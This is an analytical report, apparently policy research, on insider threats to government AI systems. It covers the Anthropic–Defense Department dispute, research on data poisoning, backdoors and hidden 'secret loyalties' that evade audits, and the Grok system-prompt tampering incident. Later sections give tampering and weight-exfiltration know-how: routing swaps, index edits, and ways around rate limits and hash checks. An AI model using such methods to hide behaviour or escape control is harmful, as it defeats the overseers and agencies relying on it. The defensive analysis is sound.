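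Michael also worried about a conversation between an Anthropic executive and Palantir, a contractor. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the case file said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before it acted that the company did not object to that use of Claude. The episode is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that it could not see what military users were doing. A company that could read their prompts would have had less need to ask Palantir, but the executive may have wanted an explanation even with that access.

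### What Anthropic said under oath

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a declaration that once a model is in place on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts that staff send. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company repeated this to a federal appeals court in April 2026, saying it had no "kill switch".

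Ramasamy also rejected the idea of drift, because a deployed model's weights stay the same however long people use it. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like an ordinary program, so to change the model it has to train a new one to replace it. Ramasamy is right that fixed weights cannot get worse by themselves, but the system can still change if someone edits the system prompt or the data the model receives.

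Before a new Claude model goes into use, cloud companies and the department test its security and behavior. They give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which had an interest in these answers. However, the government offered no evidence that the company could reach a deployed model, and it relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own argument. The government also changed its position. On March 17 Michael told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's true concern.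 They argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update with harmful behavior trained into it.

The government has a better argument about updates, because Anthropic controls what goes into each new model. The department's testers face a problem similar to that of Microsoft's digital escorts, who could not read a software update before they installed it. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, so the testers have to judge it by its answers. But they have the same problem with every company that supplies AI to the department, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

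If Ramasamy's account is right, the people to worry about during an operation are the server administrators, who copy the new weights into place, start the serving software and keep the machines patched. Claude Gov's administrators work for cloud companies, contractors or the department, and some may have accounts that let them do what Anthropic says it cannot. The dispute revealed very little about them because both sides were arguing about Anthropic.

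### How agencies switched Claude off

The response to Trump's order is some evidence that civilian agencies controlled their own access to Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks, and by the end of the following week nobody at the Treasury could use Anthropic's models. The agencies did much of the blocking on their own networks, apparently without needing Anthropic's help.

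The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to replace Claude, perhaps partly because other companies had built Claude into their products and would have to rebuild them around another model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a move to a new supplier. An agency can block a website in an afternoon, but it needs its contractors' help to remove a model from a system that staff use every day.

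### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California handled the challenge to the first label, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. She suspended all three in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026.

The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this secretly, and said that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract. She noted that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. In her view, the government violated the First Amendment by singling out Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

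Lin also found problems with how the department reached its decision. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it used one from Michael. On March 4, two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, Michael e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin did not order the department to use Claude and said it was free to choose another supplier.

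The second label rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review the label. In April that court refused to suspend it while considering the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic.

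According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. It accepted that Anthropic probably meant well. The company said it had no back door or kill switch. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using a model "trapped in amber". The ruling therefore did not depend on Anthropic being able to reach a model already in use.

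Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deliberately deceptive, because it appears in the law alongside words like "sabotage". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

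The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since they all train new versions of their models. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA complains that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but its complaint seems fair. Even a supplier that promises not to poison an update cannot give up the ability to change a model it is still developing.

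### Where the dispute stands

The label under the 2018 law remains in force, but Lin's ruling removed the other label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

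The department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September, but it is unclear how much of the removal the department had finished. According to press reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA had begun using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, around April. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

### What OpenAI agreed to

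OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. It said that other AI companies had reduced or removed their technical safeguards in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin similarly described Claude Gov's restrictions as purely contractual. OpenAI said it would keep "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around the model, and that employees with security clearances would be "in the loop".

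According to Edwards, these employees include safety researchers, as well as engineers who work alongside the customer. OpenAI also refused to supply models without safeguards or models for "edge" devices, which are computers at the place of use, such as on a drone. It was concerned that running models on these devices could make it easier to build autonomous weapons. Keeping the model in the cloud makes it easier for OpenAI to maintain its safeguards, because they don't have to run on equipment in the field.

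| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's Defense Department service |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | In the contract only | In the contract and in technical safeguards |
| Control of safeguards after deployment | None, according to Anthropic | "Full discretion", according to OpenAI |
| Company staff after deployment | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers stay involved |
| View of users' prompts | None, according to Anthropic | Unclear |

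On these terms, OpenAI appears to have more influence over a working military system than Anthropic had. A company that controls the filters can change which requests the model will answer without training a new version. The department seems to have accepted from OpenAI something close to what it said it feared from Anthropic. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or the agreement may limit OpenAI's discretion in ways the company's announcement did not explain. Amodei called the safeguards in the OpenAI deal "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked. He was criticizing a competitor on the day his own company lost the department's business, but if he was right, OpenAI has less control than it claimed.

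An engineer who is "in the loop" might only answer questions from military staff, or might read logs, adjust filters and install new versions. An engineer with the second job would be an administrator and could misuse that access as any other administrator could. A security clearance offers some protection, but Edward Snowden and Harold Martin both had one.

### What the defense law requires

Section 1512 of the annual defense law that Trump signed in December 2025 requires a department-wide policy for protecting AI systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy must cover dangers such as counterfeit parts, unauthorized access, "data poisoning" (corrupting the material a model learns from) and "jailbreaks" (prompts that bypass a model's limits). Section 1513 requires physical and cybersecurity standards, which Kraus says will become requirements in all relevant contracts.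 It is unclear whether the department has added them to contracts yet.

The term "unauthorized access" does not fit a dishonest administrator well, because the administrator is authorized to access the system. The new standards may address this, but the published summaries of the law do not mention insiders, background checks for staff or approval of a supplier's updates. The older rules on classified work partly fill the gap. Anthropic, for example, was vetted for 18 months before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to do classified work. But an engineer who helps train a model without seeing classified information may not need a clearance, and would then miss the insider threat training that cleared employees receive.

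Section 1533 is more relevant to updates. It sets up a team to write a common method for assessing the department's major AI systems, including testing procedures and security requirements. For the intelligence agencies, section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, and section 6603 calls for testing standards. Guidance binds a contractor only if an agency writes it into a contract.

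Kraus doubts that the department will apply the assessment method as cautiously as Congress intended. The department's AI strategy says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people want. The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI down. Kraus thinks the department and Congress agree more on cybersecurity, so the department may apply the standards in section 1513 more as Congress intended.

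The department's best-known contract rule for AI dates from January 2026, when Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This stops a supplier from restricting lawful uses, but it does not settle who may install a new version of a model or read the logs.

### Does the cloud personnel ban cover AI companies?

Section 1692 of the same law bans support from China and other adversary countries, and the ban probably covers an AI company's staff if they work on the department's clouds. According to published summaries, which mention no exception for AI companies, the ban depends on what a person can access. It includes indirect access, so an engineer in Beijing could not help diagnose a faulty model over a video call.

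The ban probably does not cover people who only train the model. They work on the company's own computers and may never access the department's cloud, although their work determines what the department later installs. Section 1532 separately bars AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and from the listed countries, with case-by-case exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. But it bars AI systems based on their origin, so an American company could still employ someone in China to prepare training data for a model it sells to the department. The department could close this gap in its contracts, and may already have done so in some.

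DISA's citizenship and residency requirements for administrators are stricter than the ban. If the department's June 2026 rules count OpenAI as a cloud provider, OpenAI engineers who can access the system would probably count as administrators and would have to meet those requirements.

### AI agents as maintainers

It is unclear whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, already maintain any government clouds. The defense law directs the Army, Navy and Air Force to try using AI to maintain ground vehicles, which is a different job from repairing servers. Claude and similar models can work as agents with the necessary tools. To install a patch, an agent would need privileged access, just as a human engineer does.

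The department's September 2025 cloud rules do not fit such an agent well. They require the log to name the foreign engineer and the escort. If the engineer had an agent choose the commands, the log could name both people correctly without showing that the agent had chosen what the server ran.

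## Could an administrator change a government AI model without its users noticing?

An administrator could probably change a government AI model without its users noticing, as long as the change affected few answers and those answers looked reasonable. No publicly known case involves a government system. In the nearest example, Elon Musk's company xAI said that someone changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission in May 2025. Users noticed quickly because the change was crude. Experiments with hidden behavior suggest that a more careful change could go unnoticed for much longer.

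An administrator can alter a model's behavior at several points, most of them easier to reach than its weights. The table lists these points roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Where the change happens | Access needed | Trace left | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to edit a text file or setting | A changed file, and an edit history if the company keeps one | Staff who maintain the application |
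| Filters and routing | Permission to change the serving software's settings | Changed settings; unusual patterns in the logs | Server administrators and anyone who reads the logs |
| Documents the model consults | Permission to edit the library or its search index | An edit history for documents, but perhaps not for the index | Document owners, though they may not see the index |
| Further training | The weights, training examples, specialized chips and permission to install the result | A new weights file and records of the training job | The team that trains and installs models |
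| The weights themselves | Permission to overwrite the files, and either expertise or a ready-made replacement | Files that no longer match the originals | Anyone with a trusted copy to compare |

### The change to Grok's system prompt

Editing a system prompt takes no knowledge of AI. Users normally see only the model's answers, so they have to infer any change in its instructions from those answers.

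At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on the social network X. The edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company statement quoted by IT-Online. Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions, so users could easily see that something was wrong. The problem was over after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

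xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company did not name the person or explain how they had such extensive access. Outsiders therefore have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized, and cannot tell whether an administrator made it.

xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub so the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

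Publishing the prompts helps only if the published text matches the text in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt that told the chatbot not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested automating the updates.

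On July 14, 2025, two months after the South Africa incident, xAI announced a government version of its products and a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). The department gave three other AI companies contracts with the same ceiling. xAI offered custom models for national security, models in classified settings and engineers to work alongside government customers, according to GovConWire's *Elon Musk-backed xAI unveiled a suite of frontier AI products*. Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

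The government version may not have the weakness behind the public incidents, since its prompts and administrators may be different. But in those incidents, xAI depended heavily on a large audience to notice the problem. Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of strangers could compare them. Government staff generally see only their own conversations, and those working with classified material cannot post a strange answer online to ask whether others have had one.

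### Why a narrow change lasts longer

The chance of catching a change depends on how often it affects an answer. Suppose it affects one answer in ten, and a supervisor reads 20 answers chosen at random. The chance that all 20 are normal is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. If the change affects only one answer in 10,000, a supervisor who reads 1,000 answers still has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual.

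The supervisor also has to recognize an altered answer. For example, if an assistant summarizes companies' bids for government work, an administrator could add a sentence to its prompt telling it to play down one company's late deliveries. Each summary would read well and might contain no false statement. Someone would have to read the original bid closely or give the same bid to an unaltered copy of the assistant to find the problem.

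In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from secret changes, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a general political bias fairly easy to find, because it will keep appearing when evaluators ask a model many questions on sensitive topics. But a backdoor may stay hidden during such a test if nobody uses its trigger. They also note that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. In that case, neither the prompt nor the model might look suspicious when examined alone.

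### Filters and routing

Users are likely to complain when a filter blocks too much, but they have no reason to complain when it blocks too little, because they get an answer. Someone who reads the logs is best placed to notice the change, by seeing that the number of blocked requests has fallen.

Some filters are AI models, so someone with access to their training could plant a backdoor in the filter. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which a small number of poisoned examples was enough to do this. The filter otherwise worked almost as well as before, so testers who attacked it to find weaknesses could miss the backdoor. If an agency relied on such a filter to catch a compromised model, the filter would then be compromised too.

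The serving software also controls which model receives each request. An administrator could send some requests to a weaker or altered model and leave the approved weights untouched on the disk. Outsiders may be able to detect this. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the tested commercial services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Dishonesty is one possible reason, but a company may also compress a model to save money.

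Tests for model substitution have improved quickly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported that a leading test did no better than chance when a provider swapped the model for 20 percent of requests. By October 2026, *API-TAIL* (2026) reported a test that could detect a swap affecting 10 percent of requests. The test needed a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of computing. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services in the trial.

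The newer test scores the answers against a genuine copy of the model, which the model's maker has but an agency that buys access may not. An administrator who can see which account sent each request could also redirect only one office's requests to a different model, and a test run from another office would not detect the swap.

### Documents the model consults

If an assistant searches a collection of documents before it answers, changing the documents can change its answers. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, searched the web. When users asked for its surname, it found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison (2025). When they asked for its opinion on a topic, it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI responded by changing the system prompt.

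*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which calls for more research on models that secretly serve one person or organization, mentions what appears to be the same habit. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it should match its maker's views. If that is right, nobody had to plant the habit, and a tester who found it could easily have mistaken it for sabotage.

A government assistant is more likely to search a closed library, such as an agency's manuals. Many ordinary employees may be able to edit those manuals, but the edit history should show who changed what. An administrator can make a less noticeable change by altering the search index, the catalog that the software uses to find documents. If the index leaves out one manual, the assistant will answer as though the manual did not exist, even though the manual's owner can still open it and find the text unchanged.

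### Poisoned training examples

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, such as an agency's past reports. An administrator who only patches servers would struggle to do this secretly, because the process takes specialized chips and produces a new model that someone must install. A contractor who prepares the examples might not need access to the model's weights, because they could add harmful examples and wait for colleagues to train and install the model.

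*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that an administrator who can alter a model's training text would need to add few poisoned documents. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

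Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the 13-billion-weight models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the text. Someone reading random samples could not expect to find them.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what a contractor working for an agency might do. They trained an existing Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that researchers have done less work on how practical this route is.

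It is unclear how far this result extends. The leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and gibberish is a simple behavior to teach. The researchers also controlled the training, so they did not have to get their documents past a company's filters. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. These findings do not apply to an administrator who cannot retrain the model and first gets access after it is in service.

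### Searching for a hidden objective

Several research groups have tested whether auditors can detect a planted behavior. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an exercise in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams, with different levels of access, tried to discover it. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), methods that examined the model's internal workings could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

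An agency that rents a model over the internet can only ask it questions, so its staff would have only as much access as the most restricted teams in that auditing exercise. The model's maker, and perhaps the server administrators, could inspect its internals.

Lamerton and Roger then tested a more political hidden behavior. They trained open models in three sizes, up to 32 billion weights, to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would help one particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of a kind that might benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of new test conversations that met the condition. They did it in at most 1 in 40 conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 in 100 that were about a different politician.

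The researchers then tried to detect the secret loyalty from the models' answers alone. Using five questioning techniques, they found nothing when the auditor knew only that a loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user would trigger it. Detection rose only when the auditor knew the politician's name, and even then the best result was 17 percent of attempts on one model. An automated auditing program did little better when it wasn't given the name.

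An auditor could test one politician after another, but would also have to guess which circumstances trigger the behavior. Lamerton and Roger calculate that there are soon too many combinations to test in practice. An agency could still narrow the search by starting with the people or countries most likely to benefit from corrupting its work.

Looking at the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight came from the poisoned set, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 did, one of the three with the worst rating was poisoned. These numbers are very small, but a single suspicious conversation could be enough to start an investigation. But other researchers have found ways to disguise poisoned data from such monitors, and an insider who trained a model secretly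 would have no reason to hand over the data.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic, and says auditors who see only a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty today. That may be true of a broad loyalty, which affects many conversations and so gives auditors more chances to catch it, but Lamerton and Roger studied a very narrow one. Forethought also expects detection to become harder as models get better at keeping secrets.

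These experiments all differ from an administrator altering a model already in service, because the researchers planted the behavior first and the auditors knew there might be something to find. No public study appears to have had an insider change a working system during normal use, with the usual monitoring in place, to see how long the change lasted. Such a test would also measure whether anyone reads the logs, which the laboratory experiments do not.

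### Editing or replacing the weights

Changing a few numbers in the weights at random would probably just make the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne expect this crude damage to be easy to spot in performance tests. Adding a precise hidden behavior takes much more skill. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a harmful model elsewhere and replaces the approved model's files with its files. The administrator who makes the swap needs no AI expertise if someone else has prepared the files.

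IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years looking for ways to find backdoors in finished models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reported that statistical checks of the weights worked best on small models, especially when testers had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces were too faint to detect this way. Working backward from a model to find its trigger was more successful but took far more computing. They called large language models an unsolved problem and said that no method could remove a backdoor with certainty.

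The program also found that models sometimes develop similar weaknesses by accident, when they learn a misleading shortcut from their training data. So an investigator who finds a strange trigger in a government model would still have to show that somebody planted it.

AI auditors have since made progress on detecting one kind of tampering, direct edits to a model's weights. *Lazare, veni foras*, published in November 2026, describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 examined the complete weights of models, including 114 that the researchers had edited to add a backdoor. The auditors had no original to compare against and no hint about where to look. Both the AI inspection and simpler automated checks based on it could identify the edits.

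This weakens IARPA's pessimistic conclusion only for that method of editing, because all 114 altered models were variants of three originals. A backdoor added through ordinary training may leave quite different marks. The auditors also needed the model's weights, so to check a classified model they would have to run inside the classified system, where an administrator would control what they received.

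### Comparing files and repeating tests

The simplest way to detect altered weights is to compare their hash with the hash of the originals. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file produces a different hash. A developer can also sign the hash with a secret key so that a customer can confirm where it came from. The person checking can see that two hashes differ without understanding the change, whereas Microsoft's digital escorts could not judge the commands they pasted.

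The same comparison works for system prompts, filters and routing settings if someone records a new approved version after each legitimate change. It is less useful for a document library that staff edit every day. It also cannot detect a backdoor that the supplier inserted before signing the file, which was the Defense Department's eventual argument about Anthropic's updates. Checking the file on disk also doesn't show whether someone has altered the copy running in memory.

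Repeated testing can detect changes without access to the model's files. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent AI services the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers looked for a lasting shift in the averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

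Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 model services from ten companies and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the companies to explain, xAI and one other did not reply, and two more would not share details. None confirmed a change, so outsiders don't know how many of the 37 were routine software updates, new models or false alarms. An agency could learn more by using its contracts to require companies to explain such changes.

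The method has other limits. Fewer than a quarter of the services on a large AI marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. A provider that recognized the test could keep giving it the same answer while changing the model for everyone else. A lone "x" every hour is easy to recognize, so a tester worried about a dishonest administrator should send ordinary-looking questions from ordinary accounts. Even then, the test would miss a change to one manual in a library unless a question depended on that manual.

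### Who controls the checks

An administrator who runs both the model and the hash comparison could hash an untouched copy of the weights while the server runs an altered one, or report last month's result. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular checks of the model in use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also want several people to authorize each new model, and someone independent to confirm that the installed version matches the approved one. They concede that many of their measures would slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

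Anthropic would know the correct hash for Claude Gov, but it says it cannot access the model after delivery, so it could not check the installed copy itself. The department could get the hash directly from Anthropic and compare it with the installed copy's hash on equipment that the hosting contractor does not administer. Public accounts of the court case mention tests before a new model goes into use, but not whether anyone keeps comparing the files afterward.

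The checks also need protection from senior managers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. xAI wrote the prompt, ran the review and published the public copy itself. Users noticed the problem in May, and an outside developer noticed the missing line in July.

Even a check that identified the culprit might not lead to a conviction. Prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether it covers employees who corrupt a model using their authorized access.

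Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another. The Defense Department could now do this because GenAI.mil is giving three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). If two models agree on a question and the third differs, staff have a reason to look more closely, though models that no one has tampered with often disagree too. The comparison would be much weaker if one contractor's administrators could edit the system prompts of all three.

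## Could an administrator copy a government AI model, or run it without permission?

An administrator whose account can read an AI model's weights could probably copy them, although a large model takes much longer to move than a stack of documents. Running the model without permission may be easier, because it requires no copying and sends little data out of the building. Outsiders did something similar to a company in April 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks through a vendor's systems. There is no well-known case of anyone stealing the weights of a government's model.

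### How weights differ from documents

A thief must copy nearly all of a model's weights to get a working model, whereas someone stealing documents can take only the most interesting ones and keeps whatever was copied if interrupted. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) counted the size of models as an advantage for defenders. The leading models already took up terabytes of storage, which made unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent.

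Weights are also easier to keep in one place. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with the know-how behind AI, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can give away a useful technique by talking about it or leaving it visible on a screen, but nobody can memorize billions of numbers. However, someone who steals a model's weights can also work out some of the techniques its developer used.

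The value of a copy depends on the model. If a developer has already published the weights, a thief gains nothing by copying them from a government server, unless the agency has trained the model further on its own reports. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training text, so a thief might also recover some of the agency's documents from a copy of that model.

### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up one trillion bytes (one terabyte), or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy it. The table compares this with a 500-page report, which is about one megabyte of plain text.

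| Speed of the connection | Time to move the model | Time to move the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2.2 hours | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours | Less than a tenth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | 8 seconds |

These times assume that no one else is using the connection. They would double if the model used two bytes per parameter and halve if it used half a byte.

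Limiting the rate of outgoing data could make theft very slow without much inconvenience to an office that uses the model only for text, since one megabit per second is enough for roughly 20,000 words of English. Limiting the daily total also slows theft. If only 10 gigabytes can leave the servers each day, copying the example model takes at least 100 days, however the thief gets in.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, argues that defenders could set stricter limits than this. Text generally compresses much better than model weights, so compression helps legitimate users more than it helps a thief. The paper also suggests separating the most capable model from its users. A weaker model would send it questions, receive very short answers, and write the full reply. This might suit a specialist tool, but it would work badly for a model that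 has to produce long computer programs or images.

RAND interviewed more than 30 people from government, AI companies and the security industry, and reported a "heated debate" about limiting the rate of outgoing data. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and could not be imposed without severely harming that work. The calculation supports the first view for a small office that exchanges text, and the second for a busy service with many thousands of users, whose ordinary traffic could hide a theft.

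Even a strict limit only delays copying. Three months is long enough for an alert security team to investigate a steady, unexplained flow of data, but Edward Snowden copied files for almost 11 months without setting off an alarm.

### What the calculation leaves out

A network limit does not apply to a removable drive. A portable drive that writes 500 megabytes per second could copy the whole example model in about 33 minutes. The thief would need to be near the machine or have help from someone who was, which rules out a remote engineer working alone but not a technician who visits the server room to replace failed disks.

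Some staff also have good reasons to move very large files, because someone has to bring in the weights for each new version of a model and copy them to each group of servers. With Claude Gov, people at the Defense Department or a prime contractor presumably handle the files. An extra terabyte of traffic on the weekend of an upgrade would probably look like part of it. An alarm based on volume alone would have the same weakness as the alarms that failed to detect Snowden, whose job involved moving data in bulk.

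A thief may not need access to the main copy. RAND lists targeting extra, less secure copies as one way to steal weights. An agency might have a backup, a test server and an old version that nobody has deleted, each with its own administrators. In a commercial cloud, a thief might also be able to copy the files into another customer's account at the same provider. A limit that measured only data leaving the data center would not count that transfer.

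If the limit is a firewall setting, the firewall's administrator can raise it for a few hours and then put it back. RAND's recommendations for defending against capable foreign intelligence services therefore include a limit built into hardware, which nobody can raise by typing a command.

### What a thief needs to run the copy

If the thief copied encrypted files without the key, the copy is worthless. Otherwise, RAND thought the thief would need only enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. It estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words), though that figure is old and applies to models of the time. The thief also avoids the far higher cost of training the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini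 Ultra.

To run the example model at a useful speed, a thief would have to fit it into the memory of the specialized chips that do the calculations. If each chip holds 100 gigabytes, the weights alone fill ten of them, and the model needs more memory for the conversations it is handling. The chips also have to exchange data very quickly, so ten machines in different places would not work. The thief could rent suitable hardware, but would then have to upload the stolen weights to another company's servers and leave a record of payment.

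The thief also needs serving software that works with the model's architecture. Free programs can run many published models, but a company's private design may need its own program. This is a smaller obstacle for an administrator than for most outside hackers, because the serving software is already on the machines the administrator maintains. That software also shows how the weights fit together, and it is tiny compared with them.

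Finally, setting up a large model across many chips takes skill, though engineers at AI and cloud companies do it routinely. A disgruntled contractor acting alone would probably struggle to run stolen weights. A foreign intelligence service or a rival company would already have the staff and hardware, so an insider who steals weights is likely to be working with one of them or hoping to sell to one.

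Once the copy is running, the agency has lost control of it and cannot cancel it as it could a stolen password. Any filters and audit logs that were separate from the weights stay on the agency's servers. Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude Gov were in a contract, which a thief could ignore.

### Using the model where it already runs

An administrator may be able to avoid this trouble by using the government's own machines. For example, a contractor who maintains the servers for an agency's AI assistant might want to use the model for a private client. The contractor could create an account for a fictitious person, use the access key of an office's program, or start a second instance (a running copy of the model) by loading the same weights files onto spare chips.

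| Method | What it could avoid | What might still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Create an account | A manager's approval for new users | The list of accounts, and the account's entries in the usage log |
| Borrow an access key | The program's login page and any approval step inside the program | Requests under the program's name, perhaps at odd hours or in unusual numbers |
| Start a second instance | The filters, usage log and approval steps attached to the official service | Records of chip use, of who started the job and of who read the weights files |

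A false account is the easiest to find, because the official service records its requests like any other account's. Finding it only requires comparing the accounts with a list of real staff, but the audit of US Customs and Border Protection showed that large agencies do not always manage this.

A borrowed key is harder to trace. The log shows a normal request from the office's program, but not who was behind it. A reviewer would have to notice that the program had made many requests on a Sunday night, or that the requests were unrelated to the office's work. The administrator may also be able to use the key outside the program to avoid its approval step.

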